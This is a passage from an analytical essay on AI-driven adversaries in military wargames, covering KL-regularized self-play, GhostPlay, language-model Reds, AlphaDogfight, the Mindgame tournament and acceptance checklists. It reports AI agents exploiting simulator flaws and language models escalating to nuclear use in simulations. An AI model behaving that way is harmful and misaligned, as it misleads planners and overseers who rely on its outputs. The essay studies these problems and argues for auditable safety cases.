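On the ridge, suppose Blue defends forward two-thirds of the time. A frontal attack then wins 0.4 of the time and a flank attack 0.6. Red's doctrine gives the frontal attack a probability of 0.9 and the flank attack 0.1. With λ at 0.1, the weights are

frontal: 0.9 × exp(0.4/0.1) = 0.9 × 54.6 = 49.1

flank: 0.1 × exp(0.6/0.1) = 0.1 × 403.4 = 40.3

so Red attacks the flank with probability 40.3 ÷ 89.4, or about 45%. Other values of λ give very different opponents:

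| λ | Red attacks the flank | Red wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 49% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 57% |

When λ is 1, Red mostly follows the manual but occasionally surprises Blue, and at 0.05 it almost entirely ignores the manual. These values assume that a win scores 1 point. If the designers scored it as 100 instead, they would have to multiply λ by 100 to get the same behaviour. Where good records exist, they can choose the λ that produces the Red that best predicts decisions held back from training. Otherwise, they should train several Reds with different values of λ and report the results for each.

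The figures in the table also assume that Blue doesn't adapt. If Blue retrains against the Red with λ at 0.1, the two sides reach equilibrium when Red divides its attacks equally between the road and the flank and Blue defends forward in 70% of games. Without the penalty, Blue would defend forward in only a third of games. Blue has correctly learned that the penalty discourages this Red from leaving the road, but a bolder enemy could attack the flank every time and win 61% of its games.

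The estimate of τ matters most for rare actions. If an action never appears in the records and the designers give it a probability of zero, Red will never choose it, however valuable it is. Even a small underestimate can greatly change Red's behavior. If the designers had given the flank attack a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, Red would use it 5% of the time instead of 86% with λ at 0.05. Surprise attacks are rare by nature, so the records contain the least data on the actions for which the sponsor needs it most. The designers should give every feasible action some probability and test how much the results depend on that choice.

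Much of the method's early testing used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command the European powers before the First World War. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and they must cooperate to do well, even in the version that bans conversation. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research reported that they had trained an agent for that version by self-play alone. Their method was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full game the agent learned a way of playing that was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games.

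Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues published the penalty method in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2022). In chess and Go, a program that searched ahead with the penalty predicted human moves better than pure imitation and played better. In Diplomacy, it predicted moves about as well as imitation and played much better. Later that year, Bakhtin's team built the penalty into self-play, drawing its weight, λ, from a range of values to represent different kinds of player. Two of the resulting agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, and both had a higher average score than any person who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero, which also negotiated in writing, then scored more than twice the human average over 40 games in an online league.

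In 2024, Daphne Cornelisse and Eugene Vinitsky used the same penalty to train simulated drivers by self-play, with recorded human driving as the reference. The drivers reached their goals 93% of the time, collided about 3% of the time and drove much as people do. Chatbot developers use a similar penalty to keep a language model from changing too much while they train it on people's ratings. A similar penalty also stabilised the Stratego program Ataraxos by pulling it towards random play, using a τ that gives every action the same probability.

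Diplomacy suits the method well because Cicero's developers had about 125,000 human games, played by the kind of people Cicero would face. A designer of Red usually has to derive τ from manuals or from friendly officers playing the enemy, so the penalty may keep Red close to behaviour that differs from the real adversary's.

### GhostPlay and the frigate without missiles

The GhostPlay project has published enough for outsiders to judge its opponents. A research centre of the German armed forces launched it in 2021 to develop tactics with AI. Its Red and Blue sides train against each other. *Are You REDy?* (2026), an article funded by the same centre, describes a simulation with weather, vegetation and terrain accurate to as little as 10 centimetres. This detail helps a drone use buildings for cover, but it does not make Red's decisions more like an enemy's.

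In a GhostPlay study called Wild Hornets, swarms learned to attack short-range air defences. Against an automated gun system, a swarm flying low and slow succeeded in 4 missions out of 10, and a swarm whose members coordinated succeeded in 8. The article calls the attackers Red, although they used American Switchblade drones and Israeli Spike missiles. The German Army wanted to know what drones launched from its own helicopters would need to do, so the attackers did not have to resemble a foreign enemy. The defenders did have to resemble one, but the researchers modelled them on the Gepard, a German anti-aircraft tank.

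The swarms also learned to call in the heavier Spike missiles against a Russian radar on a tall mast, which the drones could not destroy alone. According to *Are You REDy?*, it is too early to tell whether this would work in combat, but the swarms' way of cooperating appeared in the simulation two years before anyone observed it in Ukraine. A prediction that comes true is better evidence than a comparison with old records. However, the study ran about 1.8 million scenarios, so the agents may also have produced many tactics that nobody has seen since, which would make this match less convincing. The project could provide stronger evidence by publishing a dated list of its agents' tactics now and counting later how many appear in real fighting.

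*Thinking before sinking* (Borchert, Brandlhuber and Dzaack, 2025) describes a GhostPlay naval scenario in which a Blue frigate escorts a tanker past Red fast attack craft, with an AI agent controlling each vessel. *First test* (Monroy, 2026) reports that a purely defensive Blue often failed, while an early, coordinated attack on the threats greatly improved its chances.

Livsey (2025), in *Thinking Before Sinking*, a review of the study for the British journal The Naval Review, objected that the frigate barely resembled a real one. It seemed to have no anti-ship or defensive missiles, only an apparently ineffective 76 mm gun and two or four short-range guns. Livsey argued that competent attackers would certainly have beaten it, but these attackers closed in with little regard for the range of their weapons. One whose missiles could reach 150 miles came close enough for the short-range guns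 to destroy it. Livsey thought most of the runs would have earned a student warfare officer "a firm fail".

This undermines the finding about aggression. A frigate armed only with guns can attack successfully only if its enemies come within gun range. If the missile craft had stayed 100 miles away, attacking early would not have saved the frigate. Livsey acknowledges that both sides' tactics improved during training, so the learning was working. But Blue may have learned to be aggressive because Red did not fight like a competent navy.

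Livsey also could not work out the rules of engagement. The agents seemed to decide when to open fire and gained an advantage by shooting first, but the political consequences of doing so were unclear. Better simulated missiles would not correct this mismatch of aims. The rest of the review is fairly generous. The Red craft avoided the common fault of all chasing the same target, and Livsey approved of starting with a coarse simulation to avoid effects that exist only in the software. The agents were well short of human standards, but Livsey was impressed that they could do something "vaguely comparable".

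The successor project, GhostPlay@SEA, has partners who could correct the simulated weapons. Rozouvan's *Atlas Elektronik takes lead on GhostPlay@SEA naval simulation project* lists sensor models from Hensoldt, expertise in drones and ammunition from Rheinmetall, and operational requirements from a NATO centre for shallow-water operations. It lists no record of how enemy captains make decisions. Monroy reports that the designers programme the AI opponent with all available data on the enemy's equipment and soldiers, but that battlefield data from Ukraine had apparently not yet reached Germany, despite an agreement in April to exchange it.

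The partners presented their results in Berlin on 5 November 2026, at an event covered in hartpunkt's *Forschungsprojekt GhostPlay zeigt Vorteile bei KI-gestützter Taktikentwicklung* (2026). They had run more than 5,000 simulations with different combinations of crewed ships, uncrewed boats and drones. The AI learned to destroy armed speedboats first and stopped using weapons that had no effect. Defense.info's *Integration Over Numbers* (2026) reports that success depended less on the number or quality of the craft than on how well their capabilities worked together, and that tactics from language models usually lost to those from specialised AI agents.

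That last result shows which opponent is stronger, but it doesn't settle which fights more like a real navy. An agent that has practised in a simulation ought to beat a general-purpose language model there. The language model has presumably absorbed a good deal of naval history, and might lose in a recognisably human way. Officers could judge unlabelled replays of both to find out which is more realistic. The first test at sea, off Denmark, doesn't help yet, because Monroy found it unclear which technology the partners had tested.

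### Language models as Red

A language model can attempt any move it can describe, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can choose only from the actions its designers listed. The National Security Institute's Arctic game lasted five turns and began with a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT, playing Russia, blocked the way with armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, stopped exports of Arctic crude and staged video footage that made the boarding look like aggression. Few designers would have thought to list all of these actions for a trained agent.

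The fifteen NATO attachés who had played Blue, along with Russia experts who had not played, then judged how realistic this Russia had been. They found its preference for deniable pressure short of open war realistic, but thought it was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or imitated Putin's provocative personal style, and it once proposed a UN environmental conference that served no obvious Russian purpose. This was partly because the prompt penalised escalation and described Russia as a set of institutions instead of a regime with a leader.

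The model's explanations were also disappointing. The organisers asked for two or three sentences of reasoning each turn, but the model tended to describe what its move would accomplish rather than why it had rejected the alternatives. The institute's report recommends asking for those alternatives in future. This would give evaluators more to check, though a fluent explanation may still have little to do with how the model chose its move.

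Escalation is even less well understood. Russia was cautious in the Arctic game, but the scholar Kenneth Payne found that language models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe their own game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The models avoided war when they set their own agendas, although they held some nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They began to use nuclear weapons only when the designers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its terms.

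Other analysts blame the models' training texts for the escalation, since these contain much more about coercion than about de-escalation. League and Dawson suspect that the game's objectives matter more, but they played only a few runs of each version. They also let the models write their own moves, while Payne offered a menu, so they can't tell which difference mattered. For now, a sponsor who sees a language model launch a nuclear strike can't tell whether it reflects the enemy's likely behaviour or the wording of the prompt. If objectives drive escalation, that matters for reinforcement learning too, because every agent trained that way has an explicit objective.

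Letting a language model referee the game as well is riskier still. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that the model's words then determine both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. Matlin argues that no wargame of this kind should inform planning without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the game is safe for that use. Until a game has one, it is better used to test language models that might influence real decisions. This standard is demanding, but it resembles the Pentagon's existing practice of accrediting a model for a stated purpose.

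Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever play a matrix wargame as professionals do. In a matrix game, players argue about what their actions should achieve and a facilitator weighs the arguments. Cohen considers people too strange to model. They hold grudges against the facilitator, prefer some players to others, forget things, and care about survival, while a model tries to produce the best output. A model also draws on more knowledge than any real policymaker can, which makes it a less realistic player.

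Cohen is right that a language model lacks these human quirks, but human role players don't have the adversary's quirks either. Blue learns nothing about a Russian general's feud with a rival from an American colonel's grudge against the facilitator. League and Dawson note that players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to measure, that their physical and mental state varies from day to day, and that games push people to act when real governments might wait. American officers also misjudged Japan in games between the wars, even though the players were human.

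Cohen's argument is strongest for games about bargaining and persuasion, because their sponsors want to study human reactions, but it is weaker for a game about where an enemy brigade will cross a river. A sponsor of that kind of game could give the same twenty situations to a human Red team, a language model and a trained agent, and have analysts compare each one's decisions with what they know of the enemy.

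## Playing the opponent against people and using the results

Developers can test Red's strength, tactics and resemblance to an enemy before officers play against it. Those tests don't show whether people learn from playing it, or how much a commander can conclude from a game's outcome. The best-known contest between a trained agent and a military professional is a series of simulated dogfights in 2020. The Marine Corps was due to start a much longer contest, open to many more players, on 1 December 2026.

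### AlphaDogfight

DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, the turns, climbs and changes of speed that bring a pilot into position to shoot at close range. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation and a set of practice opponents of increasing skill. The simplest flew straight and level at a fixed speed. Another, meant to resemble a novice pilot, followed a script that matched the state of the fight to a prepared response, such as slowing sharply so that a pursuer would fly past. The strongest was trained by self-play and represented an expert.

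Eight teams entered agents, which fought the laboratory's agents in November 2019 and January 2020 and one another in May. In the finals that August, Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin by 16 kills to 4. Heron's agent then fought five times against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's Weapons Instructor Course, who flew using a virtual-reality headset.

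The agent won all five fights, mostly with quick kills at the merge, when two approaching aircraft first pass each other. In the last fight, Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane in which the two aircraft were turning, but still lost.

An agent that wins each fight with probability 0.55 would win five in a row about 5% of the time. The score is good evidence that the agent was better than Banger in that simulator, but it does not show by how much. The match also tested only one pilot, who was still changing tactics when it ended. Daniel Javorsek, who managed both the programme and Gamebreaker, called it "not debatable" in *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (2021) that pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it. Five simulated fights cannot establish that, especially since the agent had two advantages that it might not have in a real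 aircraft.

One advantage was what DeMay and colleagues call "perfect state information", meaning that the agent always knew exactly where its opponent was and how it was moving. The laboratory tried to offset this by giving Banger a display of the enemy's distance, angle and closing speed. But a person needs time to read such figures, while a program can use them immediately. In a real fight, the sun, a cloud or the aircraft's own nose can also hide the enemy.

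The other advantage was the head-on gun attack. According to Aviation Today, Heron's agent often got the first shot from in front at 3,000 feet or less. US Air Force training rules forbid such attacks because the aircraft might collide. Two fighters flying towards each other at 400 knots each close at about 1,350 feet a second, so at 3,000 feet they are 2.2 seconds from impact. Banger had trained for years under rules that kept both sides from shooting this way, while the agent had learned in a simulator, where collisions don't kill anyone. The match therefore partly measured the effect of a safety rule, which is still useful to know because a wartime enemy doesn't have to follow American training rules.

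DARPA's follow-on programme, Air Combat Evolution, moved the agents into real aircraft. From December 2022 the agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, and in September 2023 an agent flew it against a crewed F-16. The developers had to keep their agents within the pilots' training rules, and over 21 flights they changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The agents started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet. DARPA announced in 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to take over during the dogfights, but it did not publish who won.

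The programme therefore dealt with the head-on attacks by making the agents obey the rule. It did less to limit the agents' perfect information. Real flight adds delays and measurement errors, but the X-62A had no radar of its own at the time, so the agent presumably received its opponent's position over a data link. Those flights did not test the harder problem of a Red that has to find its enemy first.

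### The Mindgame tournament

The Marine Corps tournament, called Mindgame, is closer to a staff officer's work. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that players will command forces including drone swarms and carrier strike groups in Command Professional Edition, against an agent from the company Strategy Robot. Serving and reserve members of the American military, government civilians and defence contractors could apply until 14 November. Play runs until 1 April 2027, and no results appear to be public yet.

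The Marine Corps says the agent uses strategic reasoning and "computational game-theory techniques" to adjust its plans as a game unfolds. The Corps does not mention reinforcement learning, so Mindgame can't be treated as a test of that method. Strategy Robot's founder, Tuomas Sandholm, previously built the poker program Libratus with Noam Brown. Libratus beat four leading professionals in 2017 by computing an approximate equilibrium, refining it during play, and overnight fixing gaps that its opponents had found. The Mindgame agent may work quite differently.

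The method affects what players can learn. On the ridge, a Red that plays the equilibrium wins half its games whatever the captain does, so a captain who always defends forward loses no more often than one who varies the defence. An adaptive Red would learn to go round the flank every time. But adapting also makes Red predictable, and a clever captain could defend forward for several games to draw a flank attack, then switch to the mobile reserve. The organisers should publish which kind of opponent players faced, and whether Strategy Robot changed it during the four months. If the opponent improves in February, a fall in a player's win rate can't be used to judge the player.

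Mindgame could usefully borrow the format of the Marines' existing contest between people. According to Marine Corps University's *Road to the Commandant's Cup*, each player meets the same opponent in two simultaneous games, once as Blue and once as Red. Suppose the AI wins 80% of its games as Red and 40% as Blue. If its skill adds *s* points to an even 50% and playing Red adds *d*, then

50 + s + d = 80

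50 + s − d = 40

so *s* is 10 and *d* is 20. The AI is somewhat better than its opponents, but most of its success as Red comes from the scenario.

The tournament also departs from an earlier view of what AI should do in Marine wargames. In NTSA's *Marine Wargames Blending AI with Human Thinking* (2023), Mainz described software that still needs a person to supply the initial strategy, and objected that a "black box AI" that tells people how to win "doesn't help us become better thinkers overall". The objection is weaker against an AI opponent, since the players must still think for themselves. Whether they think better afterwards depends largely on how the organisers run the games.

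### Running the game so that people learn

Banger's first four defeats left little to practise except the opening pass. A player learns more from a Red that is sometimes beatable. The laboratory behind AlphaDogfight rated its agents on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. On this scale, a player rated *D* points below an opponent should win

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

of their games. An instructor who wants the captain to win 40% of the time should therefore pick a copy of Red rated about 70 points higher. The captain needs a rating first, from perhaps ten games against copies of different strengths, and even that will be rough.

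A weak copy of Red saved early in training plays differently from an inexperienced officer. It may drive its tanks into a corner and leave them there. Giving the finished Red a longer delay or one fewer drone usually makes a better easy opponent, because its tactics still make sense. The instructor should watch a few games at each setting before using it.

Players should know Red's limits before they start. For the bridges, they could read on a card that Red sees only what its drones and tanks report, that it takes three turns to react to a report, and that the developers won't change Red during the week. Without the card, a captain who loses to a lucky guess may decide that Red sees everything and give up on deception, which is one of the skills the game is meant to teach. The card also gives players grounds for a specific complaint if Red breaks its limits.

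After the game, the software can show what information Red had and how it rated its options, though Red can't explain its decisions as a human commander would. The log for turn six might show that Red had estimated four trucks in the south when there were only two, and had put its chance of winning at 62% if both platoons went south and 48% if it split them. The captain then learns that the feint worked and roughly how much it helped.

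The instructor can also rerun the game from turn six with a different Blue order. Suppose Blue wins 38% of 200 reruns with the original order and 55% of 200 with the alternative. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the alternative was very probably better. But a program has to play Blue for the rest of each rerun, and a captain might have made worse use of the same opportunity.

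Mindgame will give players a language model to discuss their games with. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, describes Global 21, a US Naval War College game with more than 700 participants in which analysts tried several AI tools. The paper warns that such tools can struggle to identify which individual decisions mattered. This may be easier in a Mindgame match, which is far smaller than Global 21. The Global 21 analysts kept one AI system's findings separate from their own and then compared the two. An instructor could do the same by having players write down the turning points before they ask the model.

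Players may also learn to beat the software, which is a harder problem. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) warn that people who face an algorithm instead of a thinking adversary start trying to "beat the machine". Prizes for top performers, as in Mindgame, increase the temptation, and players who find a trick can share it with others.

Organisers can detect whether players are learning only how to beat Red by also testing them against someone else. Suppose a group's win rate against Red rises from 30% to 60% over a month, while its win rate against an experienced human team rises from 45% to 46%. The players have learned about Red, and the instructor should change the opponent. If both rates rise by similar amounts, at least some of the learning probably carries over to other opponents.

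### How much evidence there is that players improve

The evidence from board games is encouraging. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 and found that the players made noticeably better decisions and chose more novel moves after AlphaGo's victories in 2016. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka (2023) studied the spread of home chess computers and found that players improved when they could train against one. Neither study randomly assigned people to train with a computer, and Go professionals studied the programs' moves as well as playing against them. Chess and Go players also compete under the same rules they train on, whereas officers train in a simulation and then fight in real combat.

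None of the military projects described so far seems to have published a controlled comparison of people trained against an adaptive Red and people trained against a scripted one. The Marine Corps is interested in whether games improve decisions, and Terrill (2026) reports in *Inside the Marine Corps' Call of Duty training experiment* that Marine Corps University has begun using a commercial shooting game to improve decision-making under pressure. But reacting quickly in a shooting game is a different skill from planning an operation.

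A proper trial would not be complicated. The organisers would randomly assign players to train for the same number of hours against either an adaptive Red or a script. Both groups would then play against people they had never met, in a scenario neither had seen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 60%, the trial would need about

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

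players in each group, if each played one test game. That is more people than most wargames have, but the Marines' contest between people accepts up to 1,000. A tournament of that size could produce better evidence than anything available now, at little extra cost. Testing the players again six months later would show whether the effect lasted.

Until someone does this, a sponsor can reasonably use a trained Red to supply practice that human Reds are too scarce to give, but should not promise that officers will command better as a result.

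### What the results can support

Suppose Red beats the captain once by sending a platoon through a wood that everyone had thought too thick for tanks. Even if Red was lucky, one win shows that the simulation allows this. That is enough reason to send an engineer to look at the wood, which takes little effort, but not to move a battalion.

A thousand runs between two programs show how often one beats the other under fixed assumptions. If Red wins 700 of them, its true win rate under those assumptions is probably between 67% and 73%. This narrow interval can be falsely reassuring because it leaves out uncertainty about the simulation itself. In the earlier example of an air-defence battery, changing the radar range by 2 km cut Red's success rate from 90% to 35%. A million runs at 40 km would estimate the 90% figure to within a tenth of a percentage point, but would not show which radar range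 is correct.

Runs between two programs also do not show what people would do. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks called it a "category error" to treat games played entirely by language models as wargames. Searching for best responses between two programs can still help a planner learn how a plan could fail, but it is not evidence that a human enemy would find the same response or that a human Blue would miss it.

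Repeated games with people do provide evidence about human decisions, but less than the number of games suggests. If ten captains each play ten games, the results are not 100 independent observations, because a good captain tends to win repeatedly. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of games by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of games per captain and ρ measures how alike one captain's results are. With ρ at 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 100 games are worth about 27. The standard error of a 50% win rate is then almost 10 points instead of 5. A hundred captains playing once each would tell the sponsor far more about captains in general, although ten games each are better for seeing how individuals learn. Mindgame's players will also be volunteers, who probably like wargames and may be better at them than the average officer.

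Planners can change a war plan on fairly weak evidence if the change takes little effort and is easy to reverse, such as posting a lookout at the wood. Changing doctrine alters the training of thousands of people, so the finding should hold up in a second simulation, in games with several human Reds and preferably in a field exercise. A purchase is the hardest to justify, because the equipment may last for decades and the case for it depends on the simulation's equipment figures. The sponsor should retrain Red against the force with the new equipment and compare the result with other uses of the same money. For example, a third escort might look excellent at first but help less once Red adapts to it, or prove to be worse value than a cheap jammer.

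### How precise models can mislead

Compton and colleagues argued in 2025 that more precise models often make wargames worse. If a human referee rules that a carrier has survived a missile attack, players can ask why and dispute the answer, but they tend to accept the same ruling from a model that presents it with a chart and a probability. They do so even though the model's data on future weapons are incomplete and its assumptions may be hidden in the code. Small errors in the computer behaviours of thousands of enemy ships and aircraft also accumulate over several days of simulated combat. Commanders may then rewrite a war plan to beat a simulated enemy that differs from the real one.

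This is a strong argument against letting a trained Red's win rate settle a question about a large war. It is weaker against using Red to suggest ways a plan could fail, because an officer can examine each suggestion separately. Human referees also have hidden assumptions, and Millennium Challenge 2002 showed that they can work backwards from the result they need, whereas an outsider can at least rerun a simulation.

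In 2025 the critics themselves recommended using models before a game to estimate the results of common engagements, and during it to work out which sensors can detect which ships. Two of them then helped to run Global 21, which used detailed simulation to find and track some of the ships at sea. The simulation needed more computers, specialists and space, and did not fit easily into a game in which players write orders and wait for results. Based on this experience, Compton and colleagues warn that designers may start to arrange turns around a model's processing time instead of the players' decisions. A sponsor who adds a trained Red should budget for similar costs, even if Red itself plays quickly.

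Javorsek told Aviation Today that older pilots tend to trust automation too little and that younger ones may trust it too much. Reviewers of different ages might therefore judge Red's results better than a group from one generation.

### How far the demand for a safety case carries over

Matlin's demand for an auditable safety case covers doctrine, policy and crisis response as well as planning. It concerns open-ended games that use language models, in which players describe their actions in ordinary language instead of choosing from a list. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) discussed games of this kind earlier. Matlin names five ways such games can fail: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation through adjudication, and failure of strategic imagination.

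Decision laundering appears to mean presenting a human choice as a machine's discovery. The risk is at least as great with a trained Red as with a language model. If the designers reward Red for sinking carriers and it learns to sink them, an official can claim that AI has proved carriers obsolete. Failure of imagination is also a risk with a trained Red, because it can't try anything outside its list of actions.

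The problems with adjudication carry over only in part. A language model that referees a game makes up the result as it writes, and may give a different one next time. A simulation applies the same rules in every game, so an auditor with access to the code can trace a result to the rule behind it. Much commercial software doesn't allow that access, and its results are then not much easier to audit than a language model's. Red also doesn't write the results of its own attacks, although it can get some of the same benefit by exploiting a flaw in the simulator. Role collapse, in which a model stops playing its character, hardly applies to an agent that never had one, but a Red trained to stay near an enemy's doctrine could still drift away from it after retraining.

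So a sponsor should ask for a safety case for a trained Red too, though this one will usually be easier to write. The case starts with a claim about one use, such as "these games can help to decide whether two escorts are enough". That claim depends on three narrower ones: that Red kept to its limits, that its wins didn't come from faults in the simulation, and that the real enemy could plausibly fight this way. Each needs evidence that someone outside the project can check. Matlin's warning that ordinary benchmarks can't establish safety also applies here, because a high win rate supports none of the three.

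The effort put into the case should match the stakes. One page is enough for an instructor running a practice game, where a mistake wastes an afternoon and perhaps teaches a bad habit, but a purchase worth billions needs a full case reviewed by a hostile reader. The original demand would also apply to Mindgame's language model for reviewing games if anyone used its conclusions to change doctrine.

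### An acceptance checklist

A sponsor can refuse delivery until the developer has supplied the following in writing.

1. **Purpose.** One sentence naming the decision or skill that the games serve, and who will play. "Explore future conflict" is too vague to test anything against.
2. **Limits on Red.** What Red can see, how long its reports and orders take, how many orders it can give, and which real force those figures describe. Include a log from a sample game that shows it kept to them.
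3. **Exploits found and repaired.** Each fault that Red used, the correction, and the results of retraining and retesting, with the name of someone outside the development team who chose the tests. An empty list more likely means that nobody looked than that the simulation has no faults.
4. **Evidence of resemblance.** How closely Red's choices match those of the enemy it represents, in which situations, and according to whom. If Red is only meant to be difficult, the document should state that it represents nobody.
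5. **Permitted uses of the findings.** Which plans, doctrine or purchases the results may inform, which they may not, and the date or software change after which the permission lapses.
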